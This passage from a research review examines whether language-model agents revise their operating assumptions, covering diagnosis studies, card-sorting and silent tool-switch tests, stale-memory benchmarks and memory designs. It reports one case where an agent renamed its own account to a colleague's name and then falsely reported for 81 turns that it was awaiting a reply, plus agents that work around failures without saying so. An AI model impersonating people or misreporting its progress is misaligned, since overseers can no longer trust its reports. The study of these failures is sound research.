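The calculation also skips working out what each theory predicts, which agents find difficult. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. In one test, the models read the full log of an investigation and chose between two possible causes. When the researchers also gave them each cause's predicted result for every experiment, the models' accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, it ranged from 51% to 74%.

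### Why a better result is weak evidence

Gogleva and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents that can repair a system also understand it. An agent could raise, lower or block the activity of each gene and see the effect on three outward traits. It then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 to health, but Opus named the right fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. An agent can restore an organism without identifying its fault because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another. The support agent might similarly find that a bill credit placates customers who are angry about repairs, and conclude that price was the problem after all.

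In organisms where experiments could separate the true fault from its rivals, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but their diagnoses in those sessions were right only 30% of the time. Lack of evidence was therefore not the main reason for the wrong diagnoses. One agent ran three different tests on the gene it eventually blamed, and each result favoured the true fault instead. It still blamed the gene after another 14 experiments, then proposed a treatment that worked.

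A change of plan is also weak evidence that an agent has revised an assumption. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty belief or other error at its source. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample excludes runs in which an agent corrected its error and succeeded, so it can't show how often agents recover.

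Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It wrongly believed that it had asked Alex, so more patience or a politer reminder would not have helped.

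Many agents don't keep a full record of their beliefs and how they change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own research used 83% of its steps for tests and none for explicit updates to its beliefs. It may have changed its mind without recording it, but an observer would have to infer that from its behaviour. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 agent runs, reports that agents revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26% of the records and ignored evidence in 68%.

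### Five tests

An observer therefore needs to test for consequences that a surface fix would not have. The five tests below combine ideas from belief revision theory with the failures that these experiments found, though no single source proposes them as a set. Beforehand, the observer should name the assumption and decide what would count as revising it.

*Transfer* is the most informative test when the agent does several kinds of work. If the support agent has given up the price theory, it should also behave differently in other tasks that depend on the theory, such as writing renewal letters or deciding which customers to call first. An agent that books repairs for people who phone to cancel, but still fills its renewal letters with discounts, has probably learned only a new response to phone calls. *EvoBelief* (2026), which describes a system that keeps testable beliefs about its environment,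 argues that a single correction can improve many tasks, including new ones, because a verified rule describes the environment rather than one task. The observer should also include a task that does not depend on price, such as resetting passwords. If the agent's behaviour changes there too, something broader than the price theory has changed.

A test of *causal dependence* checks whether the new belief produces the new behaviour. The observer can delete the note "most cancellations follow an unrepaired fault", or replace it with its opposite, and rerun the same conversation several times with everything else unchanged. If the agent books repairs regardless, its behaviour has another source, perhaps a separate rule or the model's weights. Trying both deletion and reversal is useful because a contrast is easier to interpret than a single change. Gogleva and colleagues found that agents named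 the true fault 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component, and 4% of the time when they had changed it in only one direction. This doesn't prove that the second direction produced the gain, because agents may have been more thorough with causes they already suspected.

The agent should also have retired the old belief. In AGM revision, accepting a new belief includes removing those that conflict with it, but adding a line to a memory file removes nothing. The support agent could have one new note about repairs and 200 old ones that read "price-sensitive, discount too small", and the harness might retrieve either kind. The observer should search the memory for the old belief and for rules derived from it, then test the agent in conversations that are likely to retrieve the old notes. An agent can retire a belief without deleting it everywhere.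 In the example from Chu and colleagues, the revised agent still offers discounts to price-sensitive customers but takes a different approach with customers frustrated by the service. Old notes can also remain as history if the agent no longer treats them as current.

An observer can test whether the change *survives a reset* by ending the session, clearing the scratchpad and starting a new session with only the persistent memory. Chu and colleagues similarly count a correction as genuine model revision only if it becomes a lasting asset, such as a rule or a test, and doesn't exist only in the current context. The observer should also run the new session with an empty memory. If the agent still books repairs, the new behaviour may be the model's default rather than a result of the memory.

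Finally, the change should reverse if the evidence reverses. Suppose the company fixes its repair service, a competitor halves its prices, and customers start to accept discounts again. An agent that continues to blame the service has replaced one fixed idea with another. Set-shifting experiments test for this by changing the correct rule without telling the learner. The observer has to supply the relevant cases, and enough of them. An agent that has stopped offering discounts will never find out that they work again. With the odds used above, an agent that had lost four customers in a row would need only one success to make the price theory more likely than not, while an agent that had seen all 50 conversations would need 19 in a row. These figures assume that the world has stayed the same. Belief revision theorists distinguish learning that an old belief was wrong from learning that the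 world has changed. If the agent knows that a competitor cut its prices in June, it has good reason to give its earlier records less weight. Ideally its notes would include that date, so that it does not conclude that the service theory was false all along.

These tests need some adjustment for norms. AGM grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in legal codes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars who apply it to norms have had to modify it extensively. No retention figure can show that maximum retention is the wrong goal, so norms have no equivalent of the discount calculation. An observer can still check whether a new norm carries over to other tasks, affects behaviour, replaces the old one and lasts. The relevant input for reversal would be a decision by someone with authority over the norm.

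### The opposite error

An agent can also give up a true assumption too easily. If the price theory is correct and discounts work 70% of the time, three discounts in a row will still fail about 3% of the time. A company with thousands of conversations would see this regularly. An agent that began 95% confident in the theory should still be 88% confident after one failure, so dropping the theory then would be an overreaction, though it might look open-minded in a transcript.

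Memory can make such an overreaction permanent. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an outside service, gets several timeouts and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The cause may have been a temporary limit on requests, but the stored note leaves out that possibility. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several possible conclusions, each with a probability. AGM is open to a related criticism, since its standard form of revision always accepts new information, however unreliable the source.

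Gogleva and colleagues tested this error directly. They gave models a current hypothesis, a rival and a result that could not distinguish between them, because the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise. The models switched hypotheses without justification in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model. In a simpler version, the models only had to say which hypothesis the result supported. They correctly answered "neither" in 30% to 53% of cases, and otherwise usually chose the hypothesis whose prediction was numerically closer to the result.

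An experiment on revision therefore needs a *no-change control*, a group of runs in which the old assumption remains true. In the support example, agents in both groups could lose their first three customers. In the test group, the customers would complain about unrepaired faults, and discounts would continue to fail. In the control group, they would mention a cheaper competitor, and discounts would go back to working 70% of the time. Suppose 60% of agents abandoned the price theory in the test group and 50% did in the control group. Most of the 60% would then reflect a tendency to abandon any theory after three failures, although without the control it would look like a fairly good rate of revision.

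## Do agents drop a working rule when the world changes without notice?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure how well people give up a rule that has stopped working. The tester lays out four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The participant matches each new card to one of the four, and the tester says only whether the match is right. Suppose the hidden rule is colour and, after ten correct matches in a row, the tester switches it to shape unannounced. Matches by colour then start to fail.

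A match that still follows the old rule is a *perseverative error*. One such error after each switch is normal, because the participant has no other way to discover the change. A participant who keeps matching by colour after that error is *perseverating*. Healthy adults typically need about two trials to find the new rule.

This report interprets "colour is what counts" as an operating assumption and the choice of a particular red card as a tactic. The participant's goal of matching the cards correctly never changes, so the test measures whether participants revise their beliefs, not their norms.

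### Card sorting with language models

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a text version of the test to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models chose correctly on 27% to 44% of trials. Each of the three rules applied for about a third of the test, so a model that always matched by colour would have scored about 33%. Between 31% and 50% of answers followed the previous rule, and these errors did not become less common as the models saw more feedback under the new rule.

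*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64 cards each. When the models reasoned step by step about text descriptions of the cards, they averaged 4.6 to 5.0 completed rules, compared with 4.7 for people. Claude completed five rules in every run and averaged 6.3 perseverative errors. Most of those errors were nearly unavoidable, because the rule changed five times without notice.

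The main difference is that de Langis and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering, because the human version of the test demands quick responses. When Hao and colleagues imposed the same restriction, their models completed only 0.3 to 0.5 rules on average. The two studies' results are therefore consistent for models that have to answer immediately.

Hao and colleagues also helped the models by telling them that the rule would involve a single attribute and never a combination. When they removed the statement about combinations, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell only to 4.7. Some of Gemini's and GPT-4o's flexibility had therefore depended on people ruling out other hypotheses for them. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the models did about as well when the cards were replaced with alien planetary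 systems that had different orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons.

A larger evaluation, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026), tested ten models that could reason before each answer. A model completed a rule by making five correct matches in a row. Its score for that rule was five divided by the number of guesses it needed, so six guesses scored 0.83. On the easier text version, eight models averaged between 0.76 and 0.85, close to the 0.82 average of 11 human participants. GPT-5 never returned to a rule that the feedback had already eliminated.

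The other two models did much worse. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.23 and chose a ruled-out rule 73% of the time, even though it also reasoned before answering. GLM-4.5V did well on the easier version, scoring 0.77, but fell to 0.31 when the test included a fourth attribute. Reasoning seems necessary for most models but not always enough.

| | De Langis and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Haznitrama and colleagues |
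|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | No | With and without | Yes |
| When the rule changed | After 10 to 15 trials | After 10 correct in a row | After 5 correct in a row |
| Help in the instructions | The rule will change | The rule uses one attribute | An error may mean the rule has changed |
| Result on text | 27% to 44% correct | Near zero without reasoning, human level with it | Eight of ten models near human level |

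In all three studies, the instructions included a warning that the rule could change, so an error was already a reason to question the old rule. A deployed agent would often lack this warning. The support agent's instructions, for example, do not mention that its theory about customers could stop being true at any time.

### When the tools change silently

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents no warning of changes. The agent is a scheduling assistant. In each turn, a user asks it to find a time for a meeting, such as a 75-minute one between Hiroshi and Lena on Tuesday morning, and draft a message. The harness provides three groups of calendar tools, A, B and C, which do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return only a failure notice.

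Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways. In one copy A works again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third B keeps working as a no-shift control. The control ends at turn 65, when the other two copies split again in the same way and run until turn 90. The copies start from the same saved state, so consistent differences between them come from the change. Ye ran this procedure 16 times with each of four models.

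The accuracy measure is based on the agent's calendar calls. For each stretch k after a scheduled change, s_k is the share of those calls that went to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy is the product over all K stretches:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sent half its calls to the right group in each of two stretches would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ye measured task completion separately, counting a turn as complete if the agent calls at least one working calendar tool, gathers the other information it needs, and takes no action the user did not request, such as sending the message. In the table, the completion figures cover turns 41 to 65, after the first split. The accuracy figures also include turns 16 to 40, because accuracy is the product of the shares from every stretch since the first change.

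| Model | Completion, B keeps working | Completion, A works again | Completion, C works for the first time | Accuracy with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.38 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.15 |

All four models did worst when the working group was one that had never worked before. Compared with the control, completion fell by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 28 to 41 points for the other three.

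GPT-5.5 kept calling several groups, so it completed the most work with C but had less than half of DeepSeek's accuracy. On about half of these turns it called all three, so it usually reached the working one, but the extra calls lowered its accuracy. Even in the control, where B never stopped working, it scored only 0.28. Its accuracy therefore mostly reflects how many groups it called.

GPT-5.5's habit of hedging protected it from the change without it having to work out which group was reliable. Only a quarter of its calls went to C during the 25 turns when only C worked, so it had hardly dropped its old assumptions. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in six additional runs, completing 99% of turns with about a third of its calls going to C. Hedging like this does little harm when the agent is only looking up calendars, though it slows the agent and puts more load on the services it calls.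 It would be a poor strategy for the support agent, which can't give every customer a discount, a repair visit and an early release from the contract to see which one works.

The transcripts show two ways an agent can miss a change. In one DeepSeek run, the agent settled on the group A tools at the start and ignored the switch to B and the later switch to C. At turn 41 it tried two A tools and noted "All failed". It then took meeting times from a time zone comparison tool and drafted the message anyway. It did the same for the next 24 turns. This is a surface fix because the agent worked around the failure and never questioned its choice of tools.

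In a MiMo run, the agent increased its calendar calls from three to eight when C became the working group, but all eight were to A and B. It mistook the tool failures for evidence that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email asking for other days.

Only some of these failures are perseveration, because an agent must settle on B before it can perseverate on it. By turns 36 to 40, DeepSeek was sending at least 80% of its calendar calls to B in 12 of 16 runs, and Gemini was doing so in 10. When the agents in these runs later missed C, they nearly always returned to B, which is the classic perseverative error. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its main difficulty was finding a reliable group at all.

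When Ye reran one path with a clearer error message, a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek barely changed, though each had only four or five such runs. The three models that Ye also tested in a second harness behaved much as they had in the first.

The description of the tools had a larger effect. In two other settings, cloud storage and software fault diagnosis, Ye described the groups either as competing providers or as complementary parts of one service. With cloud storage, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when they were described as complementary, but only about one when they were described as competing. Gemini also narrowed its choice in that case, but to a group that did not work.

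### Does a prompt to switch reveal an ability or supply it?

Ye also tried adding a policy to the agent's instructions. The policy told the agent to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, to switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and not to mix groups within a turn. Each model had eight runs with this prompt and 16 without it.

| Model | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt | Turns that missed a newly working group, without and with the prompt |
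|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

GPT-5.5's rise in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates how much better it became at adapting. The ban on mixing groups would have raised its accuracy even if it had learned nothing new, because its extra calls had kept the figure low. The fall in missed turns from 18% to zero is a better measure of the improvement.

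DeepSeek provides stronger evidence because it had often stuck to one group. In one run with the prompt, it had been using only B when B failed at turn 41. It tried A and then C within that same turn, and used only C from then on.

The prompt probably revealed an existing ability. It did not say which group worked or when that would change, so DeepSeek had to notice the failure, search for an alternative and remember the result. DeepSeek could evidently do all of this, but it often did not start without the prompt. The prompt also barely helped MiMo and Gemini, so its wording alone can't explain the success of the other two.

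But the people who wrote the prompt had already made the decision that most resembles a second loop, which was whether a failure is a reason to try another tool from the same group, to look for another time, or to stop trusting the group. An agent that follows the prompt does drop a false belief, which counts as double-loop learning in the broad sense used here. Because people decided what should trigger the revision, DeepSeek's success is best described as a latent ability to search, combined with a human-written rule for when to use it.

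That rule suits Ye's environment, where a tool either works or doesn't, so one failure is conclusive. It would work badly for the support agent. Suppose discounts keep 70% of customers and repair visits keep 20%. An agent that switched after every failure would offer discounts about 73% of the time and keep about 56% of customers, compared with 70% if it always offered discounts. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability uncertain in future work. It would also help to test a prompt that mentions possible changes but lets the agent decide how much evidence justifies a switch.

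Ye's design includes a no-change control and a return to the old rule, two of the checks an observer needs. It doesn't show whether a revision would survive the end of a session, because the agents had only the session's history and no persistent memory.

### Repetition without a belief

An agent may also repeat a failed action for reasons that have little to do with its assumptions. Language models tend to copy text that is already in their context, and a harness normally records a failed call word for word, followed by the error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of this record on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure compares the model's probability of writing the same call before and after the failure:

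G = log P(failed call, before) − log P(failed call, after)

G is positive if the model learns from the error. On simulated office tasks, average G was negative for all six models, so the record of the failure made them more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always chose their most likely next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. The rate ranged from zero for two models to 43% for the smallest.

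Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the call had worked. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the presence of the call's text rather than from a misreading of the error. In a second set of tasks, repairing programs, the error messages pushed two of the three models slightly away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy that code was much stronger.

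Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting the failed attempt from the record made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the context that had produced the mistake. Of the changes to the record, describing what had gone wrong without quoting the call worked best, removing 76% of the effect.

These results make transcripts harder to interpret. An agent that makes the same failed call five times may seem to be holding on to a belief when it is only copying its earlier calls. An observer could test this by rewording the record of the failure without changing its meaning. If the repetition stops, copying was probably the cause.

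It is unclear how far this applies to the much larger models that companies use as agents. Within each model family, the larger models had a weaker tendency to copy. A line fitted to all six models puts this tendency at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate.

### How often do false assumptions cause failures?

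Ye's test was designed to expose one kind of error, so it can't show how common such errors are in other work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, on progressively longer tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. Its labels agreed closely with a person's on 40 test cases (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

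One category is false assumptions, in which the agent treats something as generally true without checking whether it holds in the current case. For example, an agent that writes database queries assumed that every table had a column called "created_at" and kept inventing similar names. Another had to put a block in a bowl of a *different* colour, but put a red block in a red bowl because matching is the more common task. A third left certain files out of a change because it assumed the user owned them.

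False assumptions, forgotten instructions and limits on memory together accounted for 27.5% of failures, so false assumptions alone accounted for less. The other 72.5% came from poor planning, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment and early mistakes that later steps built on.

However, failures caused by wrong operating assumptions could exceed 27.5%, because the study counts some of them in other categories. In one example, someone renames the columns of a database while an agent is using it, and the agent keeps writing queries with the old names. The study classifies this as a problem with the environment, although it closely resembles the rule change in the card-sorting test. If the agent had also saved the old names in persistent memory, it could repeat the mistake in its next session.

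## Do agents correct stored beliefs that have stopped being true?

A *stale belief* is a stored belief that was once true and no longer is. An agent that saved a database's column names would have one if the columns were later renamed, but its failed queries would give it a reason to check. Many changes cause no such errors. Suppose a customer tells the support agent that she works from home, and the agent notes that engineers can visit at any time. Months later, while asking about a bill, she mentions the commute to her new office. She hasn't corrected the note, and nothing goes wrong until an engineer visits and finds nobody at home.

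### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such scenarios, with three questions about each. In every scenario, a user makes a remark which implies that something they said earlier is no longer true, without contradicting it outright. Both remarks appear in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of it unrelated conversation. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them.

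In a Type I conflict, a user's earlier and later remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The second remark doesn't mention commuting, so the assistant has to infer from general knowledge that the user probably isn't cycling to work now.

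The three questions test different abilities. For the cyclist, they are roughly as follows:

- *Noticing the change.* Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- *Resisting a false premise.* Since the user cycles every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- *Acting on the change.* Can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week? The question mentions neither the bicycle nor the injury.

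A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgements 95.8% of the time. The table shows selected results, with Type I before Type II in each cell. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem* (icedreamc), not from the paper. The last two rows show memory systems running on GPT-4o mini.

| System | Noticing | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
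|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% / 21% | 10% / 9% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

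Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested without special memory software, at 55.2%. It averaged 64% on Type I conflicts and 46% on Type II. Questions with false premises were the hardest for every plain model in the table. Gemini recognised 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but it usually went along with questions that assumed the old belief was still true. This matters in practice because people's requests often contain assumptions. If a colleague asked the support agent to "book the usual anytime visit", the request would reintroduce the old belief.

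Adding memory software did not reliably help. Chao and colleagues tested five existing systems on GPT-4o mini, and only LightMem beat the same model reading the history directly. The other four scored between 5% and 8%. The comparison somewhat favoured the model without memory software, because it read a shortened history that always included both remarks.

### The gap between noticing and acting

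Qwen3.5-27B detected 76% of the Type I changes but acted on only 39%. LightMem's records help explain how this can happen. When a question called for action, LightMem retrieved the newer remark 68% of the time, but 79% of the answers in those cases were wrong. The old belief was also usually still in memory. When a new remark arrived, LightMem's search for related entries found the old remark in about 60% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

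In Argyris and Schön's terms, an answer to the direct question is like an espoused theory, and the plan the assistant produces is evidence of its theory-in-use. This is an interpretation, since Chao and colleagues don't use those terms. In practice, a company that checks its support agent by asking "Does this customer still work from home?" may get the right answer from an agent that still books home visits for hours when the customer is away at work.

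On Type II conflicts, however, Claude Opus 4.6 acted correctly more often (36.5% of cases) than it noticed the change (21%). The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Questions that test noticing name the old belief, which makes the old memory easier to retrieve. LightMem ranked the old remark first for 88% of those questions, but for only 26% of the questions that test acting. A request that doesn't name the old belief can therefore lead a system to the newer remark without any comparison between the two.

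Chao and colleagues found some support for this in two Qwen models by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its context. They found little sign that the models linked the new remark to the old one. Plans were more often correct when there was more attention from the question to the new remark. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can act on new information without revising the old belief. If so, a differently worded question may bring the old belief back.

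### Revising memory as evidence arrives

Most memory systems store the new remark and leave the model to sort out any conflict when a question comes up. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that tries to settle the conflict when it writes to memory:

1. It extracts possible changes in the user's situation from each new conversation.
2. It searches for older entries about the same attribute and about others that the change might affect. A house move, for example, prompts a search for entries about commuting.
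3. A language model decides whether to keep each older entry, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.
4. When a question arrives, CUPMEM answers from the entries that are still active and blocks premises that depend on stale ones.

This raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model, GPT-4o mini. The gain was greatest for false premises, where the plain model had scored zero. Acting also improved, from 11% to 32% on Type I and from 1.5% to 43% on Type II, but remained far below noticing, which was at about 90%. A label such as "stale" is almost enough to answer a direct question, but for an open request the model still has to work out which of the user's circumstances matter.

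CUPMEM also tracks a built-in list of areas of life, such as health and routine, and has more difficulty with changes outside that list. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

Part of CUPMEM's trouble with acting probably came from the weak model it ran on. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran it with a stronger Qwen model on a small set of adapted Type II scenarios, and it scored 81% overall and 75% on acting. The adaptation may have made the task easier, though. An agent leaves a team, its teammates change the shared plans, and the agent returns to a record of what happened while it was away. CUPMEM used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as the researchers' own system, TRACE. TRACE checks old memories only when the agent returns, and it scored 59% on the same set.

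### Results from newer models

Current systems can score higher than 55.2%. On a larger set of the adapted Type II scenarios, Xiong and colleagues report 89% for TRACE with Gemini 3 Flash, including 90% on acting. With Qwen and DeepSeek models, the same method scored only 52% and 54%, so the choice of model made a large difference.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran all 400 original scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, giving it a short selection of excerpts instead of the whole history. The model scored 39.5%, and its results for acting (63.5% and 49%) were again at least as good as those for noticing (61.5% and 29%). The excerpts included both the old and the new remark in only 58% of scenarios, so some of the failures came from the search for excerpts rather than the model's reasoning.

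Sun and He also suggest that checking an answer often fails to catch a stale belief because an open-ended answer can depend on a belief without stating it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas may suit Seattle without naming the city. The usual check is to list the claims in a draft and compare each with the evidence. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this caught the stale belief in 88% of the drafts about noticing and all of those about false premises, but only 38% of those about acting.

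They therefore reversed the check, so that their system first lists what has changed about the user and then asks whether the draft fits each change. This raised the overall score to 73.6%, and the scores for acting to 80.5% and 75.5%. An earlier version of their checker had reached 68.6%. When they gave that version the same extra evidence and number of model calls, but not the list of changes, its score barely rose. The list therefore seems to have produced most of the gain over the earlier version.

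The full system also rewrote about 80% of answers when nothing about the user had changed, mostly by adding questions to confirm things that were not in doubt. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3% on *STALE*. The repair-only version is probably better for a support agent, since customers would soon tire of confirming their address in every call.

### Why a newer date can mislead

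In *STALE*, the later remark is always the right one to follow. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respond when a stale note looks recent. In a typical scenario, the model has to choose a meeting room from a prompt that contains an authoritative calendar entry for Room B and a stored note that names Room A.

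Without the stale note, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time. A plain stale note misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the other three almost never. But when the researchers made the note look as current as they could, the order reversed, with the smallest model following it 63% of the time and the largest every time.

To find out which features of the note mattered, Hu and Ramachandran used a factorial design, testing every combination of four features with two settings each. This gave 16 versions of every scenario. A feature's effect is the average rate at which a model followed the stale note in the eight versions with that feature, minus the average in the eight without it. The table shows these effects in percentage points.

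| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label that marks it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the correct entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Attribute it to an official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it before the correct entry | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A later date had about twice as much effect on the two larger models as on the smallest. A one-day difference was enough, and a longer gap added little. In a separate test, the larger models read the dates correctly, so Hu and Ramachandran suggest that these models were misled because they understood the dates and gave them weight. This is plausible, since preferring the latest information is usually sensible and a model can be misled by dates only if it can use them well. But the experiment doesn't establish it, because the models may differ in other ways.

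The same trap could arise by accident. Suppose the support agent tidies its memory file in June and re-saves its old note about the customer's working hours. If the harness dates the note by the edit instead of the conversation, the outdated belief will look newer than her remark in May about the office. Notes therefore need both the date of the observation and the date of the last edit.

When the researchers gave the models the source and date of every item, the largest model's accuracy rose from 41% to 95%, but the smallest reached only 79%. Removing the stale item brought all four models to at least 95%. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect.

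The largest model in the study has only 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about frontier models. The pattern may not continue at larger sizes, and it was not steady in the Llama models that Hu and Ramachandran used as a comparison, where a later date added 53 points at 3 billion parameters and 41 at 8 billion. The calendar was also just text in the prompt, so the models could not look anything up.

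The problem is also not specific to memory. The three smaller Qwen models followed the same wrong information *more* often when it was presented as a document than as a memory. In another part of the benchmark, the stale note was the only information available, and the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but it is hard to see what else the models should have done, since nothing in the prompt suggested that the note was out of date.

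### Revoking and overwriting old entries

Outdated memories can be worse than no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that chooses tools for processing files, where the right tool for a given kind of file later changes without notice. During this full reversal, an agent that kept every old entry active completed 21.0% of its tasks, one with no memory completed 30.9%, and one using TEPA, the paper's proposed memory system, completed 95.0%. The results were nearly the same when the agent ran real tools on real files.

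TEPA files each entry under a key, such as the type of task and file, and stores a value, such as the tool that worked. It counts the results that support or conflict with each entry, and scores the entry with the same formula Zhu and colleagues use in their memory library. TEPA revokes an entry if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five results. That rule alone would be slow to revoke a belief with a long record of success, since an entry with 40 successes would need 95 failures. TEPA also revokes an entry when its *recent* success rate drops below 34%, which it can check after only three results. It moves revoked entries to an archive, where people can inspect them but the agent no longer retrieves them in normal use. New evidence can restore an old value.

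For the support agent, the second rule would keep last year's successful discounts from outweighing this month's failures. But a short window also makes the agent more likely to drop a true belief after a run of bad luck. These simulations can't show how serious that risk is, because their tools either work or don't. The simulations also used fixed decision rules instead of a language model, so they test the memory design rather than a model's judgement.

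In the reversal test, simple overwriting, which keeps only the latest value for each key, scored 21.0%, the same as keeping everything. This was because it saved only successful results. The agent kept using the old tool, which kept failing, so there was no new success to overwrite the old entry. This resembles a competency trap, and it was caused by the rule for what to store. An overwriting system that also recorded failures might have avoided it. Even the crude method of clearing memory after failures scored 79.6%.

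Overwriting did as well as TEPA when someone stated the new fact directly. On questions about single facts that later statements had replaced, both answered 89.0% correctly, compared with 58.3% for a memory that kept everything. On questions that required chaining several facts, TEPA scored 4%, slightly below the memory that kept everything.

To overwrite an outdated note, a system must also recognise that the new note concerns the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When every note used a person's full name, a system that matched names exactly and overwrote old entries returned the current fact 97% of the time. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 17%. A more flexible name matcher raised it to 71%. An agent's own notes are likely to contain many short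 forms.

Keeping an old version of a fact alongside the new one can make a model's answers less accurate, even if the new one comes first. Murshed compared two methods that returned the same top result for every question, but only one of them removed older versions of the fact. When the results had no dates, two language models answered more accurately with the older versions removed, by 30 and 66 percentage points.

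### Which of these are operating assumptions?

Most of the beliefs in these tests are single facts, such as the room for a meeting or the team a cyclist rides for. Each affects few answers, and correcting it requires little more than replacing an entry. Some of the beliefs in *STALE* have wider effects. An assistant that thinks a user lives in Seattle will rely on this when it recommends restaurants, plans journeys or suggests what to wear. Such a belief is an operating assumption in the broad sense used here, although three questions can't show whether an assistant has corrected everything that depends on it.

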